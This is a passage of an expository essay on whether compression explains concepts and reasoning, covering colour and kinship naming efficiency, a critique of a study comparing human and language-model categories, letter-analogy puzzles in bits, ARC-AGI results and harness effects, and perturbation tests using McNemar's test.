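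Suppose four equally common shades are numbered 1 to 4 from light to dark. A speaker who sees one of them gives that shade a probability of 0.8 and a neighbour 0.2, confusing 1 with 2 and 3 with 4. One language has a word for shades 1 and 2 and another for 3 and 4. A second language has a word for 1 and 3 and another for 2 and 4. Both vocabularies have a complexity of 1 bit. In the first language, the listener can tell from the word exactly which half of the range the colour is in, so the accuracy is 1 bit. In the second, there is a 0.2 probability that the colour is one the other word covers, so the accuracy is only 0.28 bits. The bottleneck therefore favours words that cover neighbouring colours, as real colour words do.

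Each level of complexity has a highest possible accuracy, and these values form a curve. Zaslavsky and colleagues found that languages lie close to this curve and differ mostly in their position along it, from those with a few broad colour words to those with many narrow ones. Although the theory has only one adjustable parameter, it also accounts for the fuzzy borders between colour words, where speakers are inconsistent, and for the rough order in which languages seem to acquire new ones, as *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019) explains.

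That result is about languages, though, and a vocabulary may become efficient over many generations without any speaker compressing especially well. Imel, Culbertson and colleagues (2025) investigated this in *Iterated language learning is shaped by a drive for optimizing lossy compression*, using laboratory chains of learners in which each person learned an artificial vocabulary from the previous person's answers. The vocabularies moved towards the optimal curve, both for colours and for circles that varied in other ways. This suggests individual learners have at least a slight bias towards efficient categories, which repetition can amplify.

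### When optimality is too easy

Researchers have since found near-optimal vocabularies in many other areas. *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* reports that Dutch and French names for household containers are close to the optimal curve, including the overlapping names that bilingual speakers use. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, give pronouns and grammatical markers of number and tense as further examples.

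Research on kinship terms shows how much such results depend on the measure. Charles Kemp and Terry Regier found in 2012 that kinship vocabularies strike a nearly optimal balance between simple rules and informative words. They measured complexity by counting the logical rules needed to define the words, such as the rule that a mother is a female parent. In *On the Optimality of Kinship Naming* (2025), Le, Lindeman and Alhama studied English, Dutch, Spanish and Vietnamese, and measured complexity in bits instead. They estimated how often people talk about each relative by counting phrases such as "my mother" in large collections of text. They also dropped the assumption that speakers confuse similar meanings, because people don't mistake a grandmother for a brother.

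Without that assumption, near-optimality no longer distinguishes sensible vocabularies from absurd ones. Le and colleagues prove that a vocabulary's information loss equals the total uncertainty about which relative the speaker means, minus the vocabulary's complexity, plus a penalty if the listener interprets words badly. If the listener interprets words perfectly, the penalty is zero and every vocabulary is on the optimal curve. Suppose people mention four relatives equally often: two grandmothers and two brothers. The total uncertainty is then 2 bits. One language has a word for both grandmothers and a word for both brothers. Another has a word for "maternal grandmother or elder brother" and a word for the other two. Both have a complexity of 1 bit and a loss of 1 bit, so both are optimal. Le and colleagues' measure is useful for studying listeners, but it can't explain why no language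 lumps grandmothers with brothers. Colour naming is a stronger test because its measure includes which colours people find hard to tell apart, and many possible vocabularies would fail it.

In *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals*, Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2026) warn more generally that explanations of this kind must still hold under less idealised assumptions. They also discuss a competing explanation, ease of learning. Languages have simple words for "some" and "few" but apparently none for "an even number of", perhaps because such a word would be hard to learn rather than inefficient to use.

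### Do people give up compression for flexibility?

The most direct comparison between people's concepts and those of language models seems to count against compression as an explanation. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) concluded that language models compress more efficiently than people do, and that people accept "inefficient" concepts in exchange for flexibility. If that is right, compressing ever more efficiently would make a model's concepts less like people's.

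Shani and colleagues took their data from three classic studies by Rosch and by Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg, which together cover 1,049 items in 34 categories, such as furniture and birds. Participants had rated how good an example of its category each item was. The researchers looked up each item's embedding, the list of numbers a model uses to represent a word, in more than 40 models. Words with similar uses tend to have similar embeddings. They then used k-means, a standard method for sorting points into clusters, to divide the items into as many groups as there were human categories.

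On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is a perfect match, agreement between these clusters and the human categories averaged about 0.45 for the embeddings that models use as input and about 0.55 for each model's best internal layer. BERT-large, an older model with 340 million weights that learned by filling in missing words, scored 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times its size. In OLMo-7B, agreement reached about 0.45 in the first 100,000 of 557,000 training steps. Category boundaries seem to be easy to learn from text, so we can learn little from them about what a further fall in loss would add.

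Even this agreement is less certain than the averages suggest. The appendix lists agreement scores for the input embeddings of 33 models on each of the three datasets, and none reaches 0.3. For Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights, all three are below 0.04. These scores are hard to reconcile with an average of 0.45. Choosing each model's best layer after seeing the scores also raises the figure of 0.55.

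Agreement about typicality was much weaker. The researchers compared people's ratings with the similarity between an item's embedding and the embedding of its category's name, for example "robin" and "bird". For most of the models that predict the next word, the correlation was below 0.2. Word2Vec, a much simpler system from 2013, reached 0.35 to 0.44. The captions in the appendix describe a different measure, the distance from an item to the centre of its cluster, so it is unclear which comparison produced these numbers. The low correlations may also reflect the input embeddings, which are the numbers a model starts from before any processing, more than the models themselves. A model could judge correctly that robins are more typical than penguins without storing this as a distance between two input embeddings. Deeper layers did no better overall, but the researchers did not ask the models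 which bird was more typical.

### The trade-off and who measures it

To compare efficiency, Shani and colleagues gave each way of grouping the items a score,

complexity + β × distortion,

with β set to 1 and lower scores better. For |X| items in groups of sizes n₁, n₂ and so on,

complexity = log₂|X| − (1/|X|) × (n₁ log₂ n₁ + n₂ log₂ n₂ + …).

Complexity is the number of bits you learn about an item's identity from knowing its group. With eight items in two groups of four, identifying an item takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits before you know its group and an average of (4 × 2 + 4 × 2)/8 = 2 bits after, so the complexity is 1 bit. With eight groups of one item each, no bits are needed after you know the group, so the complexity is 3 bits. Distortion is the average squared distance between an item's embedding and the centre of its group.

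The models' clusters scored better than the human categories for every number of clusters tested. But the researchers formed those clusters with k-means, which seeks to minimise distortion, the average squared distance to the cluster centres in the model's own embedding space. They then scored the human categories on the same quantity.

Suppose a model's embeddings put robin at 0 on a line, sparrow at 1, bat at 2, dog at 8, cow at 9 and horse at 10. K-means will group the bat with the birds, for a complexity of 1 bit, a distortion of 0.67 and a total of 1.67. A person who knows that bats are mammals will group it with the dog, cow and horse. This lowers the complexity slightly, to 0.92 bits, but raises the distortion to 6.54 and the total to 7.46, so the better concept gets a much worse score. If we replaced the embeddings with random numbers, k-means would still find groups with less distortion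 than the human categories, even though the numbers would contain no concepts. This control would show how much of the reported gap comes from the method.

The complexity of the human categories is not a good measure of human compression either, because it depends only on the sizes of the categories, and the psychologists who compiled the lists decided how many items to include. Rosch's 1975 study had 552 items in ten categories. If the categories were all the same size, their complexity would be 3.32 bits, the highest possible for ten categories. If Rosch had listed 300 birds and 28 items in every other category, the complexity would have been lower without any change in how people think.

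Adding the two terms is also a problem because compression is measured in bits and distortion in squared units of distance. Doubling all the numbers in an embedding quadruples the distortion but leaves the relations between words the same. With β fixed at 1, this rescaling can change how much weight compression gets relative to distortion. The appendix examines how the balance between the terms varies with β, but this does not remove the advantage the model gets from having distortion measured in its own space.

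The study also did not measure flexibility. Shani and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that human concepts serve flexible generalisation and causal reasoning, and infer that this is why people's categories look inefficient. They acknowledge in an appendix that their measures do not directly capture all aspects of human abstraction or reasoning. People may plausibly keep extra detail because it could be useful later, and Chollet's argument against compressing a policy too early supports this idea, but the study's scores are not evidence for it.

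In the paper's one test of usefulness, Shani and colleagues compared the trade-off scores of 13 models with their results on MMLU, the exam-based benchmark, and concluded that compression efficiency "does not predict functional capability". The main text gives the correlation as r = −0.20 and ρ = 0.51, but the appendix shows that 0.51 is a p-value, the probability of a correlation at least this strong if the two measures were unrelated. With 13 models, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about −0.68 to 0.39. The data are therefore compatible with a fairly strong tendency for better compressors to do better, but also with a moderate tendency in the opposite direction. The trade-off score also seems to depend heavily on the model's family. The four Gemma models all score between 2.26 and 2.47, while their MMLU results range from 37 to 72 per cent. Conklin and colleagues, using a different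 measure of compression, found that it did predict performance.

Other researchers have begun to rely on *From Tokens to Thoughts*, which appeared in 2026 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Xie and Alanwar, for example, cite it for the claim that language models compress more than people do. This may be true, but it needs better evidence.

### Why colour words look efficient and bird categories do not

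The colour study found human categories near-optimal and Shani and colleagues found them inefficient, but both can be right because the studies measured efficiency differently. In the colour study, accuracy means how well a listener can recover the colour, and the space of colours reflects human perception. Shani and colleagues say they lacked an external relevance variable, the Y in the information bottleneck, and used closeness within each group instead. Human categories can therefore be efficient for the things people need to know and still look wasteful in a language model's embeddings. If we measured distortion in a space built from people's own similarity judgements, the models' clusters would probably look wasteful instead.

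A language can keep more detail without being inefficient. One with eleven colour words uses more bits than one with three, but both can lie on the optimal curve, where a language gets as much accuracy as possible for the bits it uses. In *Evolution and Compression in LLMs*, Imel and Zaslavsky (2026) tested language models on colour naming with the same curve used for human languages. Only Gemini 2.0 reproduced the wide range of solutions found in human languages, while the other models settled on low-complexity vocabularies. Most of the models therefore compressed harder than many human languages do, which supports part of what Shani and colleagues suspected. But the results don't support the idea that people are inefficient. People seem to choose a different point on the curve, at least for colour.

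### What a fair test would need

Most importantly, the test needs a target that neither the people nor the models supply. An independent team could write several hundred questions with known answers about the 1,049 items, such as whether a thing floats, whether it breaks when dropped and whether people eat it. The team would have to fix the questions and their weights before anyone analysed the results. People and models would then sort the items themselves, under the same instructions and into the same number of groups. Researchers could calculate how many bits each sorting stores about the items and how many it provides about the answers, then compare both with the best possible trade-off between the two.

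The choice of questions determines which bits are wasted. Suppose four of eight animals can fly, and half of the flyers and half of the others live near water. Sorting the animals by flight alone takes 1 bit, and sorting them by both features takes 2. The second bit is wasted if all the questions are about flight, but worth having if half of them are about water. A compressionist can therefore explain almost any human category as efficient for some set of questions, so the questions have to be fixed in advance.

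Researchers need to measure flexible use separately, with tasks that played no part in the sorting. Participants might regroup the items for a new purpose, such as finding things to stand on to reach a high shelf. Or they might learn that robins have a certain enzyme and judge which other animals are likely to have it. Shani and colleagues' conclusion would gain support if people's groups fell further below the best trade-off than the models' groups did, and if, among both people and models, those with less efficient groups did better on the new tasks. If people stored more bits than the models but stayed just as close to the best trade-off, a wider target would better explain their flexibility, and compression would remain a good account of their concepts.

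## Testing whether compression explains analogy and rule-finding

Suppose abc changes to abd. If ijk changes in the same way, what does it become? Most people say ijl, which replaces the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. But ijd is defensible too, because the rule may be to replace the last letter with d, and so is ijk, because the rule may be to replace every c with d. If people see analogies by finding short descriptions, the rule that gives ijl should be the shortest of the three, and we can check this by counting the bits needed to describe each rule.

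### A letter puzzle in bits

Douglas Hofstadter devised puzzles like this one in the 1980s to study analogy without the complications of everyday knowledge. Suppose our code has eight equally likely operations, which take 3 bits each, and 26 equally likely letters, which take 4.7 bits each.

| Rule | Bits | Answer for ijk |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the last letter by its successor | 3 + 3 = 6 | ijl |
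| Replace the last letter by d | 3 + 3 + 4.7 = 10.7 | ijd |
| Replace every c by d | 3 + 4.7 + 4.7 = 12.4 | ijk |

The successor rule is 4.7 bits shorter than the next-shortest rule, so a predictor that weights rules by length, as Solomonoff induction does, would assign ijl 26 times the probability of ijd.

Suppose we remove "successor" from the code and change nothing else. A rule that produces ijl must then spell out both new letters, d for abc and l for ijk, which takes 15.4 bits. "Replace the last letter by d" still takes 10.7 bits, so ijd now has the shorter rule, by the same 4.7 bits. The answer changes even though the puzzle and the principle of choosing the shortest rule stay the same.

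The computer scientist Antoine Cornuéjols proposed in the 1990s that a good analogy minimises a longer sum. Let S be the source (abc and its change), T the target, and M_S and M_T the models that describe them. The sum is

L(M_S) + L(S|M_S) + L(M_T|M_S) + L(T|M_T).

The term L(M_T|M_S) is the length of the description needed to adapt the source's model to the target. It is zero if the rule carries over unchanged, but a small adaptation can be worthwhile if it makes the target easier to describe.

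In Hofstadter's puzzle, for example, the string mrrjjj takes 28.2 bits when written as six separate letters, and the unaltered rule gives mrrjjk. Written as the groups m, rr and jjj, it takes 14.1 bits for the letters and 9 for the lengths, at 3 bits per number. Adapting the rule from letters to groups adds 3 bits, for a total of 26.1, and gives mrrkkk. The lengths also count up from one, so two operations can replace the three numbers. The total is then 23.1 bits, including the bits needed to adapt the rule from letters to lengths, and the answer is mrrjjjj.

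Hofstadter thought mrrjjjj was the best answer, although people more readily offer mrrkkk. Codelength may explain why mrrjjjj seems satisfying once somebody points it out, but not how anyone comes up with it, which was what interested Hofstadter. Copycat, a program that Melanie Mitchell wrote as Hofstadter's student, builds groupings and correspondences in many small, partly random steps and tends to drop those that fit badly.

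Copycat was also tested on xyz, whose last letter has no successor. It answered xyd most often but rated wyz more highly. The answer wyz treats xyz as a mirror image of abc, running back from the end of the alphabet, so the first letter changes to its predecessor. If our code has an operation for "mirror image", wyz takes 6 + 3 = 9 bits, compared with 10.7 for xyd. Without that operation, we have to specify "first letter" and "predecessor" from scratch, which brings wyz to 12 bits and makes xyd the shorter answer to encode.

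In 2017 Pierre-Alexandre Murena, Jean-Louis Dessalles and Cornuéjols designed a small language for describing letter strings and compared description lengths with people's answers. The answers people preferred usually had short descriptions. This is evidence for the compression account, but the researchers chose a language that suits the way people see letters. That choice may explain much of the result, as the choice of connectives may in Feldman's theory of concepts.

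### Where the vocabulary comes from

Dedre Gentner's structure-mapping theory (1983) concerns richer analogies, such as the one between water flow and heat flow. Water flows through a pipe from a full beaker to an emptier one because the pressures differ, and heat flows along a metal bar from hot coffee to an ice cube because the temperatures differ. According to the theory, people match relations, ignore surface features such as wetness, and prefer to carry over a whole system of connected relations.

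Codelength could explain that preference. Suppose the account of the water has five relations at 10 bits each. Restating them for heat would take 50 bits, while replacing four terms (water, pressure, beaker and pipe) at 6 bits each would take 24. For a single relation with two terms, replacing the terms would take 12 bits and restating the relation would take 10, so the analogy wouldn't save any bits.

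David Chalmers, Robert French and Hofstadter objected in 1992 that programs built on Gentner's theory start from human-written descriptions that already contain the matching relations. They thought the hard part was producing those descriptions. The same objection applies to our code, which contained "successor" before the puzzle began.

A compressionist can answer that choosing the vocabulary is also compression, over a longer stretch of experience. Stating the order of the alphabet takes about 88 bits, because 26 letters have 26 × 25 × 24 × … × 1 possible orders. Once we have it, a puzzle like ours takes 6 bits instead of 15.4, so ten such puzzles save 94 bits, more than the alphabet took to state. But adding operations also makes every rule longer, because a code with sixteen operations needs 4 bits for each instead of 3. A learner that minimised the total number of bits would therefore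 keep the operations it used often. DreamCoder, a program that Kevin Ellis and colleagues presented in 2021, similarly adds a routine to its library when doing so shortens the programs it has already found.

I think this answer works for a learner with a history. It can't help with one isolated puzzle, because nothing in abc and ijk would save enough bits to offset the 88. The learner also needs a starting vocabulary, and when there are few puzzles, the choice of vocabulary matters for the same reason the invariance constant does. The account therefore predicts that people with different pasts will draw different analogies, which is partly why researchers have tested language models on altered alphabets.

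### Grid puzzles with unfamiliar rules

François Chollet's ARC puzzles test rule-finding with a vocabulary that he tried to fix in advance. A solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, usually two to six, in which one hidden rule turns each input into its output, and then applies that rule to a new input. In the original set, now called ARC-AGI-1, one rule shifts objects one pixel to the right, and another extends a line that turns whenever it meets a wall. The solver has two guesses, and a guess counts only if the grid size and the colour of every cell are right.

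No two puzzles share a rule, so remembering past answers helps little. The rules draw on ideas that almost everyone has, such as objects, counting, simple geometry and the pursuit of goals. This makes the puzzles an unusually direct test of the compression thesis. If finding a rule is a matter of finding a short description, then a program that has roughly these ideas and searches for the shortest description of the examples should often get the answer right.

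*First Steps of an Approach to the ARC Challenge* (2021) applied minimum description length to the ARC puzzles. Its models describe what a grid contains and can be used to parse and generate grids. At the time, the best contest entry solved 20 per cent of the contest's tasks by a brute-force search through chains of hand-written transformations.

### CompressARC, one puzzle at a time

*ARC-AGI Without Pretraining* (Liao and Gu, 2025) reports the purest test so far. Its program, CompressARC, starts each puzzle with an untrained network of 76,000 weights and tries to compress that puzzle alone, with the answer grid left blank.

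Imagine a short program that has to print the whole puzzle, including something in the blank grid. It works in three steps:

1. It generates a block of random numbers, z.
2. The network turns z into a probability for each colour in each cell of every grid.
3. The program draws colours from those probabilities, with a correction that makes all the known grids come out exactly right. Nothing constrains the blank one.

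Random numbers take almost no bits to specify, because any will do. Steering z towards particular values takes more bits the further those values depart from pure chance. The length of the correction in bits equals the surprisal of the known grids under the network's probabilities. CompressARC adds these two lengths and adjusts both z and the network's weights to reduce the sum, without ever receiving a reward for a right answer. This takes 2,000 small steps and about 20 minutes. CompressARC collects the network's guesses for the blank grid along the way and submits the two most frequent, giving less weight to early and uncertain ones.

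CompressARC solved 20 per cent of the 400 public evaluation puzzles and 34.75 per cent of the 400 easier training puzzles. On the evaluation set, its score rose from 1.25 per cent after 100 steps to 10.75 after 300 and 19.25 after 1,000, then levelled off. Liao and Gu report that an average person solves 76.2 per cent of the training set.

Liao and Gu also looked inside z for a puzzle in which the solver has to colour boxes according to their position. Of the 18 arrays of numbers that made up z, 14 ended up with no information. The other four held the positions of the dividing lines and a table that matched colours to directions. This is close to how a person would state the rule, and CompressARC found it only by minimizing the number of bits. But they call this a lucky run. In some repetitions, one of the four necessary arrays also lost its information, and CompressARC then usually failed.

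### What CompressARC leaves out of the count

CompressARC's objective isn't quite the length of a complete description. It leaves out the bits in the trained weights, although each puzzle has its own. At 16 bits each, 76,000 weights take at most 1.2 million bits. By comparison, the seven known grids in a puzzle with three examples and a test input take only about 21,000 bits, even at the largest size of 30 by 30 cells in ten colours. Liao and Gu admit that leaving the weights out is "somewhat reckless" and think that compressing them might improve the results. They also count errors in the known grids more heavily than bits in z, because this worked better, so the objective isn't a simple sum of the two lengths.

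A more important qualification is that Liao and Gu built assumptions about the puzzles into the program. The network treats all colours, rotations, reflections and orderings of the examples alike, so singling out one colour or direction requires bits in z. Special layers shift patterns by one pixel or carry information across the grid in a straight line. Separate code treats black as the background and predicts the size of the answer from simple regularities. Liao and Gu used the training puzzles to guide this design, although the program itself never has access to them.

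CompressARC's failures follow closely from its design. It can crop, fill gaps, connect dots and move things short distances. It can't count, rotate or rescale a shape, repeat an operation many times, tell whether a region is connected, or simulate an agent that moves about. In a puzzle that continues a pattern from the edge towards the middle, it extends the pattern correctly for a short distance and then guesses. "Colour each shape by the number of its holes" is a short rule for a person but a long one for a network with no layer for counting, as in the letter puzzle without "successor".

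It is therefore hard to say how much of the 20 per cent comes from compression. As a control, Liao and Gu trained a standard image network on each puzzle's examples alone, and it solved 3 of 400 puzzles (0.75 per cent). But that network also lacked the special layers, and it scored zero whenever the input and output differed in shape. A better control would keep CompressARC's network and remove only the penalty for information in z. A brute-force rule search with no learning solved 40 per cent of a private set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, which shows how much a good hand-written vocabulary can achieve by itself.

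Mithil Vakde's work is a useful warning against crediting compression too quickly. *New Pareto Frontier on ARC-AGI* describes an ordinary transformer with 28 million weights, trained from scratch for about two dollars, that solved 27.5 per cent of the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation puzzles. Earlier networks had mostly learned to predict only the output grids. Vakde trained this one to predict the inputs as well, reasoning that compressing everything together would expose more shared structure, much as Sutskever had argued about raw text. Vakde called compression a "best guess" at why the method worked and mentioned other possible explanations, such as how the network represented the positions of cells.

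The next version solved 44 per cent of ARC-AGI-1. According to *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in just 70 cents*, the largest gains came from more varied data, twice as many layers and a more modern design. Vakde had also dropped unsupervised training, so predicting the inputs can't have been essential to the method, though it may have helped the smaller network. Vakde reports in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* that the improved version solved only 7 per cent of ARC-AGI-2.

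### AlexNot and the search for short programs

ARC-AGI-2 came out in 2025. Its designers removed the puzzles that brute force could solve and usually combined two or more rules in each new puzzle. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that people without any training can solve all of them. CompressARC scores about 4 per cent on this set, according to ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the contests.

AlexNot does better with no neural network. Case and Danger describe it in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (2026) as a search for programs that best compress a puzzle's examples. A program's score reflects both its errors and its complexity, in the spirit of the two-part sum L(D|M) + L(M). An evolutionary search varies the promising programs, guided by pattern-matchers built around basic ideas. People can read every program it finds. AlexNot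 keeps many candidate programs, with an approximate probability for each, so it resembles a very small Solomonoff mixture.

AlexNot scored 13.33 per cent on the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation set, using 30 seconds of ordinary processor time per puzzle, at a cost of $0.000035. That is 16 of 120 puzzles, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 8 to 21 per cent. The comparison with CompressARC's 4 per cent is loose, but both programs look for short descriptions, and AlexNot seems to do so much more successfully. They differ in the rules they can express and in how they search through them.

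Case and Danger draw a similar conclusion under the heading "Compression Is Not All You Need", and they give search and pattern-matching separate roles. AlexNot's programmers supplied its pattern-matchers, although a compressionist could plausibly argue that people's pattern-matchers are compressed experience. Search is harder to explain as compression, for the same reason AIXI's planner was. Two programs that measure length the same way can find different rules in 30 seconds, because the measure doesn't determine which rules they try.

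### How the winning systems work

Larger systems have since far outperformed both programs. The ARC Prize contest requires entries to run within fixed computing limits, and its 2025 winner scored 24 per cent on the private ARC-AGI-2 set. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* set a target of 85 per cent for 2026, the contest's last year. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that four teams passed it and that the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, scored 91.25 per cent.

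| Benchmark | System | Score | Set of puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | CompressARC | 20% | Public |
| ARC-AGI-1 | Vakde's second transformer | 44% | Public |
| ARC-AGI-1 | OpenAI's o3, 2024 | 87.5% | Semi-private |
| ARC-AGI-2 | AlexNot | 13.33% | Public |
| ARC-AGI-2 | NVARC, 2025 winner | 24.03% | Private |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Fields Model, 2026 winner | 91.25% | Private |

Many of these systems use codelength, but few use it to choose the shortest explanation. NVARC, a team of two researchers at NVIDIA, started from a pretrained language model with 4 billion weights and trained it further on puzzles, which minimises codelength just as pretraining does. Many strong entries keep training during the contest, on the examples of the puzzle they are about to solve. This is CompressARC's method with a pretrained model instead of an untrained network. Faisal names this kind of adaptation and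 symbolic reasoning as sources of the gains in 2026.

The 2025 runners-up, the ARChitects, used codelength more directly in one version of their solver. They rotated, reflected or recoloured the puzzle and scored each candidate answer by the probability their model gave it in every variant, with higher probability meaning fewer bits. Suppose one candidate takes 2 bits in the original puzzle and 9 after a rotation, while another takes 4 bits in both. The solver picks the second because its total is 8 bits, compared with 11 for the first. Increasing the number of variants from 8 to 32 made the selection more stable. But the total includes only the bits needed to encode the answer given the trained model, and leaves out the length of the rule.

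Johan Land's solver, which uses no such sum, scored 72.9 per cent on ARC-AGI-2's semi-private set at $38.99 per task. It generates candidate answers by reasoning in text, images and computer code, and a judge model then reads all the reasoning together and chooses an answer. Land found that this could recover a correct answer that most of the candidates had missed, which majority voting can't do.

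Symbolic search can also improve the results of trained networks. Case and Danger combined AlexNot with NVARC's solution and scored 31.53 per cent on the contest leaderboard, up from NVARC's 24.03 per cent in 2025. The size of the gain means that AlexNot probably found some short rules that NVARC's network had missed.

The winning scores alone can't show whether the models succeeded through compression or through prior knowledge and familiarity with this kind of puzzle. A compressionist would say that pretraining has compressed so much experience that the model starts with a good vocabulary, and that training on the puzzle then finds a short description in that vocabulary. But *ARC Prize 2025* argues that the reasoning of leading models still depends on how much relevant knowledge they have, and warns that familiarity with the benchmark can contaminate its scores. Even if each private puzzle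 has new rules, the models may already be familiar with that kind of puzzle.

### ARC-AGI-3 and the effect of the harness

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, replaces the grid pairs with 135 small games. A player gets no instructions, so it has to try actions, work out the rules and the goal, and carry what it learns from one level to the next. The score compares the number of actions it needs with a human baseline, so blind trial and error lowers the score.

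In early results, GPT-5.5 scored only 0.43 per cent and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 only 0.18 per cent. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examined 160 replays and described the difference between the models in terms of compression. Opus quickly settled on a theory of each game and acted on it, but the theory was often wrong. In one game it settled on the idea of a timer and spent its opening moves clicking on things to fit that idea. GPT-5.5 considered more theories, including correct ones, but rarely committed to one. In a game about reflection, it identified the mirror effect but then tried Tetris, Frogger and Pong as explanations.

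"Compression" is a metaphor in this analysis, because nobody measured bits. Still, the analysis raises a problem for the thesis, because the shortest theory that fits a few observations may be wrong. Like AIXI, a player needs to explore as well as compress to find out which theory is right.

Scores on the same games then rose quickly, partly because the harness changed. A harness is the software around a model in a test, which controls what the model sees, remembers and may do. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol with its reasoning retained and the oldest messages summarised instead of dropped. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent,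 and it produced a sixth as much text.

In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported 62.7 per cent with a standard harness, in which the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write, and 99.9 per cent with a provider adapter, which preserves hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. These headline scores used different settings for how long the model reasons. At the "high" setting, the model scored 54.8 per cent with the standard harness and 99.9 per cent with the adapter. At "max", it scored 62.7 and 98.6 per cent. At the same reasoning setting, the adapter therefore raised the score by 36 to 45 points.

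Faisal reports that by December GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 100 per cent with an adapter and 70.3 per cent without one. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 97.5 per cent with an adapter and 49.8 per cent without. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led on the standard harness with 81.2 per cent. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepts that different settings create a parity problem but considers them fair if developers report the settings and the cost.

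Both sides of each comparison used the same weights, so the model's predictive loss on any fixed text was also the same. A 45-point difference between two harnesses therefore can't come from how well pretraining compressed its data. A study that plots such scores against loss has to use one harness throughout and account for the models' reinforcement learning.

The result does suggest a role for another kind of compression. A long game produces far more observations than a model can hold in its context, and the model does better with a good summary than with only the most recent messages. ARC Prize observed that Astra turned unfamiliar games into compact sets of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state and planning moves. Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 per cent of levels. Contest entries have also managed memory without shortening it.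 Faisal describes a prize-winning paper by Alexis Fox and co-authors whose method keeps the complete history and lets the model search it with code. The leading entry in ARC Prize's mid-year contest was a small language model that wrote and ran Python programs as it played.

### Whether the right answer came from the right rule

We can't tell from a correct grid or a completed level which rule the solver used. In one of the games ARC Prize replayed, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions while working from the false theory that a click teleported its character. The error didn't show on that level, but the next one required the game's real mechanism, which was matching shapes and pushing them. Opus 4.7 kept its theory and never recovered.

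Melanie Mitchell's group checked for this more systematically in 2025 using ConceptARC, a set of simple puzzles that each test a basic concept such as "inside" or "above". They asked people and several reasoning models for both the rule and the answer grid, and judged whether each stated rule was the intended one, an unintended one that happened to fit the examples, or wrong. When the models received the grids as text, the best of them matched people's accuracy, but their rules captured the intended concept less often than people's did. When they received images, their accuracy fell sharply, although they stated many of the rules correctly and failed only in applying them. Judging the models by accuracy alone would therefore have overrated them on text and underrated them on images. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the proportions may well be out of date.

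An unintended rule isn't necessarily a failure of compression. Text versions of the puzzles represent colours as digits. Suppose the intended rule is to keep the larger of two shapes, and in every example the larger shape also has the higher digit. For a model reading digits, "keep the higher number" may be the shorter rule, because it takes one comparison and no counting of cells. A person looking at red and blue shapes would never consider it. Both solvers would have chosen the shortest rule in their own vocabulary, but only the person would have chosen the intended one.

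Stated rules are imperfect evidence too, since a model may describe one rule and apply another. For a stricter check, an experimenter could write the stated rule as a program, run both the program and the model on new grids where the larger shape has the lower digit, and compare their answers. The program's length, in a language fixed beforehand, would also give the codelength of the rule the model appears to use, which the benchmark scores don't provide.

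## Changing familiar problems to tell reasoning from retrieval

The grid check, in which the larger shape gets the lower digit, is a perturbation test. The experimenter changes the surface or the rules of a familiar problem in a way that should barely affect a solver that reasons, then compares scores on the two versions. The score of a solver that relies on stored answers should drop more, because the altered problem no longer matches those answers.

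Some changes to a problem affect only details that reasoning should ignore, such as the names, numbers or wording in an arithmetic problem. Others alter a rule and state the change, as when Tom's language had "dax" and "wug" instead of "cousin". Surface changes mainly detect memorised answers, while rule changes can also detect a solver whose procedure is genuine but has the usual rule built in.

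A good test has five steps:

1. Choose familiar problems that models of this kind usually solve, and write an altered version of each.
2. Keep the difficulty the same, with as many steps, numbers of similar size and a text of similar length.
3. Ask a simple question to check that the solver has understood any new rule.
4. Give both versions to people as well as to the model, with the same instructions and enough room to answer.
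5. Compare the results problem by problem.

In the first step, the experimenter must not select only problems that the model being tested has just solved. Suppose the model has an 80 per cent chance of solving each problem on any attempt. If the experimenter keeps only the problems it solved the first time and gives them to it again unchanged, its score will fall from 100 per cent to about 80 per cent.

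### Counting losses and gains

Here is an invented example. A model solves 92 of 100 original problems and 71 of the 100 altered versions.

| | Altered version solved | Altered version missed |
|---|---|---|
| Original solved | 67 | 25 |
| Original missed | 4 | 4 |

Models often give different answers when they try the same problem twice, so a few losses and gains would occur even if nobody had changed anything. McNemar's test is a way to check whether the losses outnumber the gains by more than luck would explain. It uses only the 29 problems whose result changed. If the alteration made no difference, each of these would be as likely to be a gain as a loss, and we would expect about 14.5 of each. The statistic is

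(25 − 4)² ÷ (25 + 4) = 441 ÷ 29 ≈ 15.2.

By chance alone, the test statistic would exceed 3.84 about one time in 20 and 15.2 about one time in 10,000. The fall is almost certainly real, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 11 to 31 points.

McNemar's test doesn't show why the score fell. If people's scores also fall by 21 points, the altered problems were probably just harder. Reading the 25 problems that the model solved only before the change can also help explain the fall. If 20 of them have larger numbers than before, arithmetic errors are a more likely cause than reliance on memory. The model still solved 67 of the 92 problems it had solved before the change, so the fall doesn't mean that it had recalled all 92 answers.

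### Familiar tasks with a changed rule

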